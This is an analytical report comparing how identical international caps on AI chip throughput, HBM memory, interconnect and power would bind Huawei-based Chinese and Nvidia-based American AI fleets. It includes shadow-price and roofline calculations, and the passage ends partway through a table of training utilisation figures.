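# How caps on chips, memory, interconnect and power would bind Chinese and American AI fleets differently

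## The four hardware limits and the two fleets

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, which they gather by the thousand in data centres. Because the chips come from only a few factories, several researchers have proposed that governments limit AI by limiting its hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for an international agreement on AI. The United States and China have not agreed on any cap on AI hardware.

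If China and the United States agreed to identical caps on AI hardware, the caps would affect them differently because the two countries run different machines. Four properties are natural candidates for a cap: how many calculations per second a country's AI chips can perform, how much fast memory they carry, how quickly they can pass data to one another, and how much electricity they use.

As a rough calculation, suppose the list allows each country one gigawatt of power for its AI computers and one million H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power, where one H100e is the throughput of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's directory of large sites, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. A Chinese fleet of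 the same kind would use up its gigawatt at about 480,000 H100e, less than half of what the list allows. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's. At that ratio, a million H100e of Nvidia hardware would need about 0.84 gigawatts, so the American fleet would reach its computing limit before its power limit.

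A fleet's binding cap is the one it reaches first. In this example, that is power for China and arithmetic for the United States. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which are rough because Horinger also holds chips older than those in the flagship system and Nvidia has since released newer machines.

### What a chip does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce text, a chip multiplies those weights by other numbers that represent the words so far and adds up the results, billions of times over. Training does the same on a huge body of text and adjusts the weights as it goes. The chip's logic die, a single piece of silicon full of arithmetic units, does this work. Arithmetic throughput is the peak number of operations those units can perform per second.

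The weights also have to be stored close to the logic. Leading chips keep them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit right beside the logic, and thousands of tiny wires connect the two. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for instance, puts two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package, which people loosely call a chip.

A chip's memory is limited in both capacity and bandwidth. Capacity, measured in gigabytes, determines how much of a model the chip can hold. Data reach the arithmetic units at a rate set by bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second. A chip holding 100 gigabytes of weights can read all of them 40 times a second at 4 terabytes per second, but only 16 times at 1.6. This difference matters a lot when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the weights again at each step. It matters less when the model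 processes a prompt, because the chip then does far more arithmetic on each byte it fetches.

Huawei sells its current chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions. According to Epoch AI, both use the same compute die, so a cap on operations would count them as the same chip. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, which suits reading prompts, while the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second, which suits writing answers.

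Geometry helps explain why arithmetic and bandwidth don't grow at the same rate as chips get larger. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area, and with it the room for arithmetic units, but only doubles the length of its edge, where the connections to memory and other chips sit.

### Networks and power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip waiting for data does nothing useful. Designers therefore connect a limited group of chips, called a scale-up domain, with their fastest network, so that the group works almost as one machine. A slower network connects the domains to each other. In Nvidia's GB300 rack, the domain has 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others and receive as much, but the rate falls to 100 gigabytes per second for traffic that leaves the rack.

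A cap on interconnect has to specify which bandwidth it limits. Injection bandwidth is the rate at which one chip can send data into the network. It doesn't show whether the network can deliver all the data when every chip sends at once. Bisection bandwidth is the rate at which data can cross from one half of the system to the other when every chip in the first half is sending. In the Nvidia rack, 36 chips sending 900 gigabytes per second each make 32.4 terabytes per second, and the network can carry all of it, so engineers call it non-blocking. A system with narrow shared links between its halves could have the same injection bandwidth but far lower bisection bandwidth. Advertised figures can also differ from those used by analysts. Nvidia quotes 1.8 terabytes per second for the link that Epoch AI counts as 0.9, because Nvidia adds the two directions together.

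Available power limits how many chips can run at once. Where that power is measured also matters. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and the building need electricity too. A cap on a site's power would therefore cover everything the owner adds around the chips, including network equipment, which a cap on operations would not cover.

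### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Different chips can be compared in H100 equivalents (H100e). An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its 8-bit rate by 1,979 trillion, or its 16-bit rate by 989 trillion if it has no 8-bit mode. Each Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

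American export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit figures, 1,979 × 8, give almost the same result. The rules multiply by bit length so that a chip doesn't look twice as powerful merely because it works with shorter numbers. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 8,000, equivalent to half an H100e.

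The two units give mostly consistent results, but both depend on arithmetic alone, so they miss differences in memory. IFP, an American think tank, points out that Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more, and more advanced, memory. That memory makes the H200 better at running models, an advantage neither unit measures.

Software doesn't show up either. Epoch AI cites measurements on one type of Nvidia rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second with one program for running models and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia. So an H100e of Ascend hardware probably does less work today than an H100e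 of Nvidia hardware. No cap on physical properties would correct for that gap, and better software could shrink it without anyone adding a chip.

### Many weaker chips, or fewer strong ones

Huawei's manufacturing partner, the Chinese foundry SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chips on a process that fits about 224 million. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects the twofold gap in density to last through 2030. Package design and other choices make the gap in speed larger than the gap in density. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers.

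Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips of an older type, the Ascend 910C, across 16 racks, of which twelve hold 32 chips each and four hold the switches. A fast network across so many racks needs optical links, and Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers in one system, the vast majority for the scale-up network. The system delivers almost twice the arithmetic of an Nvidia rack from the same period but uses 4.1 times the power.

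Nvidia also announced a 256-chip system with optical links, in 2022, but dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. It instead limited the scale-up domain to 72 chips in one rack, connected by copper cables with its own NVLink technology, and relied on software to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei can't keep the network non-blocking at that size. It arranges the chips in layers, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system, and traffic between distant chips has to share links. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into the network, slightly more than a Blackwell chip can in its rack. Huawei hasn't published the bisection bandwidth, so outsiders can't tell how close the 8,192 Ascend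 chips come to working as one machine. Nvidia is moving partly in Huawei's direction, with a 576-chip domain planned for 2028 that uses copper inside the racks and optics between them.

An "Ascend fleet" made only of Huawei systems and an "Nvidia fleet" made only of Nvidia systems are useful simplifications of these two designs.

### What the two companies make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much larger, with 0.88 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the extreme end of the uncertainty ranges.

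| | Chips in 2026 | H100e in 2026 | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 0.59 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | 3.9 |

The last column, a simple division, shows that Nvidia would get more than six times as much arithmetic for each chip it was allowed. A cap on the number of chips would therefore affect the companies very differently from a cap on operations.

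Adding up the parts supports Huawei's total. Epoch AI splits the 1.5 million chips into 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C, a mix that largely depends on which kinds of memory Huawei can get. The 1.07 million chips of the 950 type, at half an H100e each, make 0.54 million H100e. The CloudMatrix figure of 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second from 384 chips gives 0.79 H100e per 910C, which adds 0.34 million, for a total of 0.88 million. Each 910C counts for more than its successor, the 950, for which Huawei cut the two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

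### What the two countries hold

These are the outputs of two companies, and neither represents a national total. Nvidia sells worldwide. According to Epoch AI's reading of the company's disclosures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue.

The American fleet also relies on chips other than Nvidia's. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), with data to the end of 2025, lists Google as the largest single owner of AI computing power, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. TPUs supply almost 4 million of that. Production has sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments by Broadcom, Google's chip partner, at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

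TPUs matter for the design of caps as well as for the totals. Google connects up to 9,216 of its v7 chips in a single pod, with optical switches between blocks of 64. If an American negotiator proposed limiting the size of scale-up domains to restrict Huawei's 8,192-chip systems, the limit would also restrict Google.

China's fleet also mixes chips from several suppliers. They shipped about 4 million AI cards in China in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Huawei 812,000, which was only about half of the domestic cards. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head supplied 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chipmaker Cambricon supplied 116,000 each.

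Epoch AI, however, found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power. Both findings can be right, because IDC counted cards while Epoch AI counted operations, and Nvidia had sold China the H20, a chip it weakened to comply with export rules.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives the newest figures for each country's total, based on customs records and domestic production data. It reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds from the same data that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number.

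China has 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, so its average chip has about half the throughput of the average chip elsewhere. The gap between the chips Huawei and Nvidia are making in 2026 is much larger, at sixfold. The fleets differ less partly because China owns many Nvidia chips and the rest of the world still runs many old ones. Calculations that compare a pure Ascend fleet with a pure Nvidia fleet will therefore exaggerate how differently today's national fleets would respond to a cap.

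Epoch AI's ownership data give China a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, against 71% for the five big American companies. Two omissions can explain most of the gap between this share and the higher estimate. The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total was around 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so adding the median raises China's share to between 8 and 9%. The count also leaves out chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei, which by IDC's figures came to more than 800,000 cards in 2025.

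The number of smuggled chips remains the least certain figure for either fleet, and it may be higher than Epoch AI's median estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, that would be over 700,000 H100e, and the count would probably be higher because Nvidia chips generally need less power than Huawei's. If China declared its fleet under an agreement, its government would have to decide whether to include these chips.

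Chips can also be owned in one country and located or used in another. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China. If a Chinese company rents chips in a third country from a foreign owner, the chips are neither Chinese-owned nor located in China, so only a cap on use would count them toward China's total.

The stock of chips behind all these shares is changing fast. Nvidia alone is expected to produce more computing power in 2026 than the 20 million H100e the whole world had accumulated by the spring. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. The American fleet will soon consist mostly of the strong chips that Nvidia and Google are shipping now. Whether China's fleet comes to resemble the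 Ascend fleet depends on how many Nvidia chips continue to enter the country.

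## How to tell which cap binds

Finding the binding cap takes one division for each resource. Suppose a country builds its fleet from identical systems, and each system uses an amount *a* of some resource, such as power. An agreement caps the country's total use of that resource at *K*. Factories, imports and the grid also limit how much the country could get with no agreement at all, and *S* stands for this supply limit. The lower of *K* and *S* is the real ceiling, and dividing it by *a* gives the number of systems the resource can support. Doing this for every resource *j* and taking the smallest answer gives the largest possible fleet:

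$$n_{\max} = \min_j \frac{\min(K_j, S_j)}{a_j}$$

If the smallest answer comes from a cap, that cap binds and the others have slack. If it comes from a supply limit, no cap binds, so the agreement isn't limiting the fleet.

*K* and *S* have to measure the same thing. A cap on a country's holdings limits a total, so *S* has to be the total the country could have accumulated by a given date, rather than what factories deliver in a year. *S* usually rises over time, and the binding limit can change as it does.

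The rule works for national totals of operations, memory and power, because these add up across systems. It doesn't work for a limit on the size of a scale-up domain, because that limit determines which machines a country may own, not how many.

This is a small linear program, a problem of maximizing one quantity while staying within limits on several others. The shadow price of a limit is how much the best possible result improves when the limit rises by one unit. For an AI fleet, it is the extra H100e that a country gains from one more megawatt or one more petabyte of HBM. In a tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare, a toolmaker with ten days for gathering stones can earn 160 shekels. With an eleventh day he could earn 170, so the shadow price is 10 shekels a day. It holds for only one extra day, because after that his plan would call for more slingshot kits than customers want to buy, and demand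 becomes the limit. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, a limit with slack has a shadow price of zero, since nobody gains from more of something they haven't used up.

### Heavy use and short supply

How much of a resource a machine needs (*a*) is separate from how much of it a country can get (*S*). Huawei's machines use a lot of power, but Patel and colleagues argue that electricity is not China's weak point. They point out that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has, and they think silicon limits Chinese AI. With plenty of power and few good chips, it makes sense to use power freely, for instance on optical links. In the United States, the usual complaint is that AI is short of power, even though American machines use less of it per operation.

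China has both problems with HBM. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made HBM in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and would pair 2.7 times as much computing power with each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the gap in HBM supply to shrink to 11 times as Chinese memory factories expand, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times.

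If China and the United States accepted the same HBM cap, and it was low enough that both reached it, the 73-fold gap in memory supply would disappear. The 2.7-fold gap would remain, because it comes from the design of the chips. If the cap was too high for China to reach, it would not limit China for now, and it would reduce the supply gap only to the extent that it held back the United States.

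### What each system uses

The figures below compare the CloudMatrix 384 with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack from the same period. They are estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. One PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second, here on 16-bit numbers. The last three columns are calculated by division.

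| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix per PFLOPS | NVL72 per PFLOPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HBM capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 164 GB | 77 GB | 2.1 |
| HBM bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 4.1 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.3 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

For each operation, the Huawei system uses more of everything. The extra memory and bandwidth help when a model generates text, but the extra power has no benefit. A cap on HBM would count the extra memory against Huawei even though it is useful.

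The arithmetic figures are fairly reliable. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by a Huawei executive, also gives up to 300 PFLOPS for 384 chips. NVIDIA advertises 360 PFLOPS for its rack, twice the figure in the table, because it counts a mode that skips zeros in specially prepared models. SemiAnalysis lists 2.5 PFLOPS per chip without that mode, or 180 for the rack. An agreement would have to specify which figure to use, since the higher one would halve the number of racks an American fleet could hold under the same cap.

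The power figures are less certain. The table's penalty of 2.3 times per operation and Patel and colleagues' 2.5 both come from SemiAnalysis, so they don't confirm each other. If the Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts, Patel and colleagues' ratio of 4.1 for total power implies about 136 for the Nvidia rack instead of 145. NVIDIA's technical documentation page *Hardware* gives about 120 kilowatts, which would raise the penalty to 2.8, but that figure may leave out equipment that SemiAnalysis includes.

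### Three caps at once

Take the caps of one million H100e and one gigawatt again, this time with the table's figures, and add a third cap of 100 petabytes of HBM. Suppose that neither country reaches a supply limit first. One CloudMatrix 384 counts as 303 H100e and one NVL72 as 182. Each cap on its own would then allow the following fleets:

| Cap | Largest Ascend fleet | Largest Nvidia fleet |
|---|---|---|
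| 1 million H100e | 1,000,000 H100e | 1,000,000 H100e |
| 100 PB of HBM | 617,000 H100e | 1,319,000 H100e |
| 1 GW of power | 543,000 H100e | 1,255,000 H100e |

The power cap limits the Ascend fleet to about 543,000 H100e, or roughly 1,790 systems. The fleet would then hold 88 petabytes of HBM, 12 below the memory cap, and leave almost half of its allowed operations unused. The Nvidia fleet reaches the full million H100e allowed with about 5,490 racks, which use 0.8 gigawatts and hold 76 petabytes of HBM, below both the power and memory caps.

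For the Ascend fleet, the shadow price of power is 543 H100e per megawatt, a little under two CloudMatrix systems. The shadow prices of HBM and operations are zero, because raising those caps would add nothing. For the Nvidia fleet, raising the operation cap by one H100e would add one H100e, and more power or HBM would add nothing.

Like the value of the toolmaker's extra day, these values hold only over a limited range. The Ascend fleet would run out of HBM once its power cap had risen by 136 megawatts. Beyond that, another megawatt would add nothing, and another petabyte of HBM would add about 6,200 H100e. A Chinese negotiator who won a large increase in the power cap alone would therefore gain only about 74,000 H100e. To reach a million H100e, the fleet would need 1.84 gigawatts and 162 petabytes of HBM.

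The power cap could fall to 0.8 gigawatts without reducing the Nvidia fleet's computing power. Below that level, each megawatt removed would reduce it by 1,255 H100e, more than twice the Ascend fleet's loss, because the Nvidia fleet gets more computing power from each megawatt. In percentage terms, the two fleets would lose equally, since each shrinks in proportion to its power once power binds.

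The uncertainty in the power figures matters more for the Ascend result than for the Nvidia one. With a penalty of 2.5 times and the same Nvidia rack, the Ascend fleet would stop at about 500,000 H100e instead of 543,000. With NVIDIA's figure of 120 kilowatts per rack, the Nvidia fleet would need 0.66 gigawatts instead of 0.8. Neither change affects which cap binds. But if a CloudMatrix 384 drew less than 492 kilowatts, 12% below the estimate, HBM would limit the Ascend fleet before power did. An outside estimate could be off by that much, so it is safer to say that power and HBM both come close to binding. For the Nvidia fleet, power would bind only if each rack drew more than 182 kilowatts, which might happen if the cap were measured at the building's meter, because it would then include cooling.

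Supply limits can change which cap binds, if any. Suppose China could gather only 60 petabytes of HBM, a figure invented for this example. That is enough for 370,000 H100e, which would draw 0.68 gigawatts. None of the three caps would bind, and China could sign the agreement without giving up any chips it could build. Raising the power cap would not let it build more, but each extra petabyte of HBM, manufactured or smuggled, would add 6,200 H100e. If the supply then grew by 50% a year, it would pass 88 petabytes within a year and the power cap would start to bind. So a government considering a cap above its current supply would also want to know when it expected its supply to reach that cap.

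Companies can also change how much of each resource they use by redesigning their products, but a redesign helps only if it saves the resource that binds. Epoch AI notes that Huawei could put less memory with each unit of computing power, but this would take more logic per chip, and the shortage might then move from memory to SMIC's wafers. Under the three caps here, Huawei would gain little, since the Ascend fleet already has HBM to spare and is short of power.

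Real fleets also mix machines. Suppose the owner of the Ascend fleet, which is already at its power cap, could get 100,000 H100e of Nvidia hardware. Running it would take 80 megawatts, so the owner would have to switch off 43,000 H100e of Ascend systems, for a net gain of 57,000 H100e. The supply limit on Nvidia hardware therefore also has a shadow price, about 0.57 H100e for every H100e obtained. With no power cap, and enough room under the other caps, the gain would be the full 100,000 H100e.

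### Why the cost of a cap depends on the work

So far the calculations have counted peak operations, but a chip often runs below its peak because it is waiting for data. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model of this. It depends on a program's operational intensity, which is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches from memory:

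attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × operational intensity)

On a graph, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat, forming the roofline that gives the model its name. The corner, or ridge point, is at the intensity equal to peak arithmetic rate divided by memory bandwidth. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound, and programs above it are compute-bound.

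Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic of the older one but the same peak memory bandwidth, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. In the model, a program that performed one operation per byte ran no faster on the newer processor. Under a cap on operations, the newer processor would still have counted as about four times as much computing power.

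The ridge point is about 244 operations per byte for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and 312 for the NVL72. Huawei's system has more memory bandwidth relative to its compute, so it reaches peak compute throughput at a lower arithmetic intensity.

Token generation has low arithmetic intensity because the chip rereads the weights at each step. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes token generation as memory-bound and prompt processing, which resembles training, as often compute-bound.

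*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) calculates the intensity of token generation for one layer of a model with N × K weights, serving M sequences at the same time. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per sequence, so the layer performs 2MNK operations. At two bytes per weight, it reads 2NK bytes, so its intensity is M operations per byte. With a single user, a CloudMatrix 384 would therefore reach less than half a percent of its peak. With 32 users it could reach 13%, and the Nvidia rack 10%.

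Operators serve users in batches for this reason, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. But large batches make each user wait longer. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's system generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip when the limit on each user's wait for a token was 50 milliseconds. When the limit was 15 milliseconds, the system had to use smaller batches and generated 538.

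Long conversations are another obstacle because the model stores intermediate results for every conversation and rereads them for each new token. Users with different conversations can't share these results, so adding users adds memory traffic as well as arithmetic. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculates, for one family of models, that intensity levels off 5 to 22 times below the ridge points of the two chips it considers. In that case, token generation stays memory-bound no matter how many users the operator adds.

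The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. Xu says Huawei designed the 950DT for both token generation and training, because both need high memory and interconnect bandwidth. A training run can be compute-bound in its large matrix multiplications and still lose time elsewhere.

Real chips can also fall well short of the roofline. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared an H100 with an L40S, an Nvidia chip with less than half the memory bandwidth, on a small model with 32 sequences and 32-bit arithmetic. The L40S matched or beat the H100 on four of five operations, because such small tasks left much of the H100 idle. Comparisons based on bandwidth are therefore upper limits, like those based on peak arithmetic.

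With that reservation, the Ascend fleet in the model has 54% of the Nvidia fleet's arithmetic capacity under the three caps, but 69% of its memory bandwidth (about 2.2 million terabytes per second against 3.2 million). On paper, the caps would put China further behind in training than in generating text.

If the operation cap were the only cap, and both countries had enough memory and power to reach it, each fleet would have a million H100e and the two would be equal in compute-bound work. The Ascend fleet would have 28% more memory bandwidth, so China would have the advantage in token generation if Huawei's software could use that bandwidth.

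## Caps on arithmetic throughput

A cap on arithmetic throughput limits how many operations per second a country's AI chips could perform if all of them ran at full speed. Inspectors could calculate the total from a list of chips and their specifications, without seeing what the chips run. But a chip has a different full speed for each number format, so an agreement also needs a counting rule. The choice of rule can change the number of chips a country may own by a third or more, and the effect differs between the two sides.

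### The number format changes the count

NVIDIA lists a server with eight B300 chips at 108 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, 72 on 8-bit numbers and 36 on 16-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure is the ordinary, or dense, speed, but the 8-bit and 16-bit figures include the zero-skipping mode, which doubles them. The dense speeds per chip are therefore 13.5, 4.5 and 2.25 PFLOPS. NVIDIA's specification for a complete server, the DGX B300, has the same 4-bit and 8-bit totals, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* also gives 13.5 PFLOPS per chip at 4 bits.

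The B300's TPP is therefore 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 at 16 bits, 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 at 8 bits and 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 at 4 bits. The Ascend 950DT's TPP is 8,000 at both 8 and 4 bits, because halving the bit length doubles its speed from 1 PFLOPS to 2. Going from 8 bits to 4 triples the B300's speed, because Nvidia gave that chip extra 4-bit arithmetic.

A cap of one million H100e corresponds to a total TPP of about 15.8 billion. The table shows how many chips of each type would fit under it. Rubin is Nvidia's newest generation, which is now entering full production.

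| | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Chips allowed, 8-bit rule | Chips allowed, 4-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,980,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 440,000 | 293,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 140,000 | 113,000 | 113,000 |

If the cap switched from the 8-bit rule to the 4-bit rule, the owner of a B300 fleet would lose a third of its chips and the owner of an Ascend fleet would lose none.

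With Rubin, the gap is between 8 and 16 bits instead. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that its 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are about 3.5 times those of the GB200, but its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times as high. Nvidia widened the arithmetic units only for the short formats because it expects most AI work to move to them. At 16 bits, Rubin's TPP is only 64,000, so a 16-bit rule would allow 247,000 Rubin chips instead of 113,000. An American negotiator would have good reason to propose that rule, and it would sound reasonable because 16 bits has long been the usual format for training.

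A rule based on 8-bit integer arithmetic would have an even bigger loophole. Nvidia removed nearly all of this arithmetic from the B300, which performs about 0.19 quadrillion such operations per second, against 4.5 quadrillion for the older B200. The rule would count a B300 as one twenty-fourth of a B200, although the B300 is the better AI chip.

Counting each chip in whichever format gives the highest TPP would remove these loopholes, but the rule would still have to define peak speed. Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOPS for Rubin at 4 bits, but the dense figure is 35. The higher figure relies on new circuitry that skips zeros as they turn up in the data, so the real speed depends on how many zeros there are, and Chu and colleagues say many engineers doubt that it will help much. Counting the advertised speed would reduce the Rubin allowance from 113,000 chips to 79,000. Owners can also set in software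 how much power a Rubin chip may draw, which affects its speed, so the rule would have to specify a power setting too.

### A cap on the total or a cap on each chip

A cap on total throughput mainly affects the country with more computing power. If each country were capped at a quarter of the present world total, the United States, which has 72% of that total, would have to switch off nearly two thirds of its capacity. China, which has 10%, could expand its capacity to two and a half times the present level before reaching the cap.

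A cap on each chip mainly affects the country with faster chips. An agreement might let each country own any number of chips but limit each chip's TPP to 16,000, about that of an H100. The Ascend 950DT's TPP is half that limit. The B300's is 2.3 times the limit by an 8-bit count and 3.4 times by a 4-bit count, and Rubin's is almost nine times the limit. Nvidia would have to go back to chips like the H100, and supplying a million H100e would take a million of them instead of 440,000 B300s. It would then need more packages and network links for the same arithmetic, as Huawei already does.

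A per-chip cap, like a limit on the size of scale-up domains, restricts which machines a country may own but not how many. It would make growth more expensive for the United States without stopping it. It would also lead to disputes over what counts as one chip. A B300 package holds two logic dies. If Nvidia sold them separately, each would have a TPP of about 18,000 by the 8-bit count, close to the limit in this example. Two of them on one circuit board might do nearly as much work as the banned package.

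### How the gap per chip will change

The effect of a per-chip cap on Nvidia relative to Huawei would depend on the gap between their best chips. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4 bits and 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits. Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin has a dense speed of 35 PFLOPS at 4 bits, which is already 17.5 times the Ascend 950's.

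Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 960 uses the same manufacturing process as the 950, and the process Epoch AI expects for the 970 packs transistors only about 20% more densely, so most of the fourfold gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Both increase losses from manufacturing defects. If Huawei succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived four years earlier. For 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960 at 4 bits, a wide range because Nvidia hasn't settled the chip's design.

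In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of transistors in the same footprint can hold up to twice as much logic, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. Huawei is starting with its phone chips, where it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre for the 2026 model. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic, the 990, is due in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process using 5-nanometre-class dies. Nvidia is likely to stack logic in 2028, on a denser process.

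Stacking is much harder with AI chips than with phone chips, because AI dies are larger and a stack works only if every layer works. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies are good, so about half of the two-layer stacks made from them would work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 1% of two-layer stacks. Huawei can improve these yields by reducing defects or using smaller dies, but the plan is far from certain.

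A limit of 16,000 TPP per chip would not restrict Huawei in 2026, but it could restrict later chips on its roadmap. If the Ascend 960 doubles the 950's speed, it would be at the limit, and the 970 and the stacked chips after it would be illegal. By accepting this cap because it hurt only Nvidia, the Chinese government would give up the main way Huawei hopes to catch up. A cap on total throughput would not have this effect, because it applies regardless of how many chips perform the operations.

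### Peak speed and useful work

A cap on total throughput counts each chip's peak speed, which no chip sustains throughout a training run. If Huawei's less mature software keeps its chips further below their peak, the same cap would allow China less useful work, even though an operation counts the same on any chip.

The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the peak speed of the chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained a model with 718 billion weights on Ascend chips. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks and so uses only 39 billion weights for each token. This saves arithmetic, but the chips have to exchange a lot of data to get each token to the right sub-networks.

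The team's baseline model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The team then rewrote the software to do arithmetic while data was travelling, keep fewer intermediate results in memory, and merge small operations into larger ones. MFU rose to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips.

The closest Nvidia counterpart is Beam, a mixture of experts with 501 billion weights that the AI developer Reflection trained on 6,144 B300 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% when training ran steadily. The average was 18% because training restarted many times and took about half an hour to get back to speed each time. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports similar medians, between 18.7% and 20.7%, for two much smaller models trained on older Nvidia chips, H100s.

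| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, baseline | about 4,000 Ascend | 18.9% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, improved software | about 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% |
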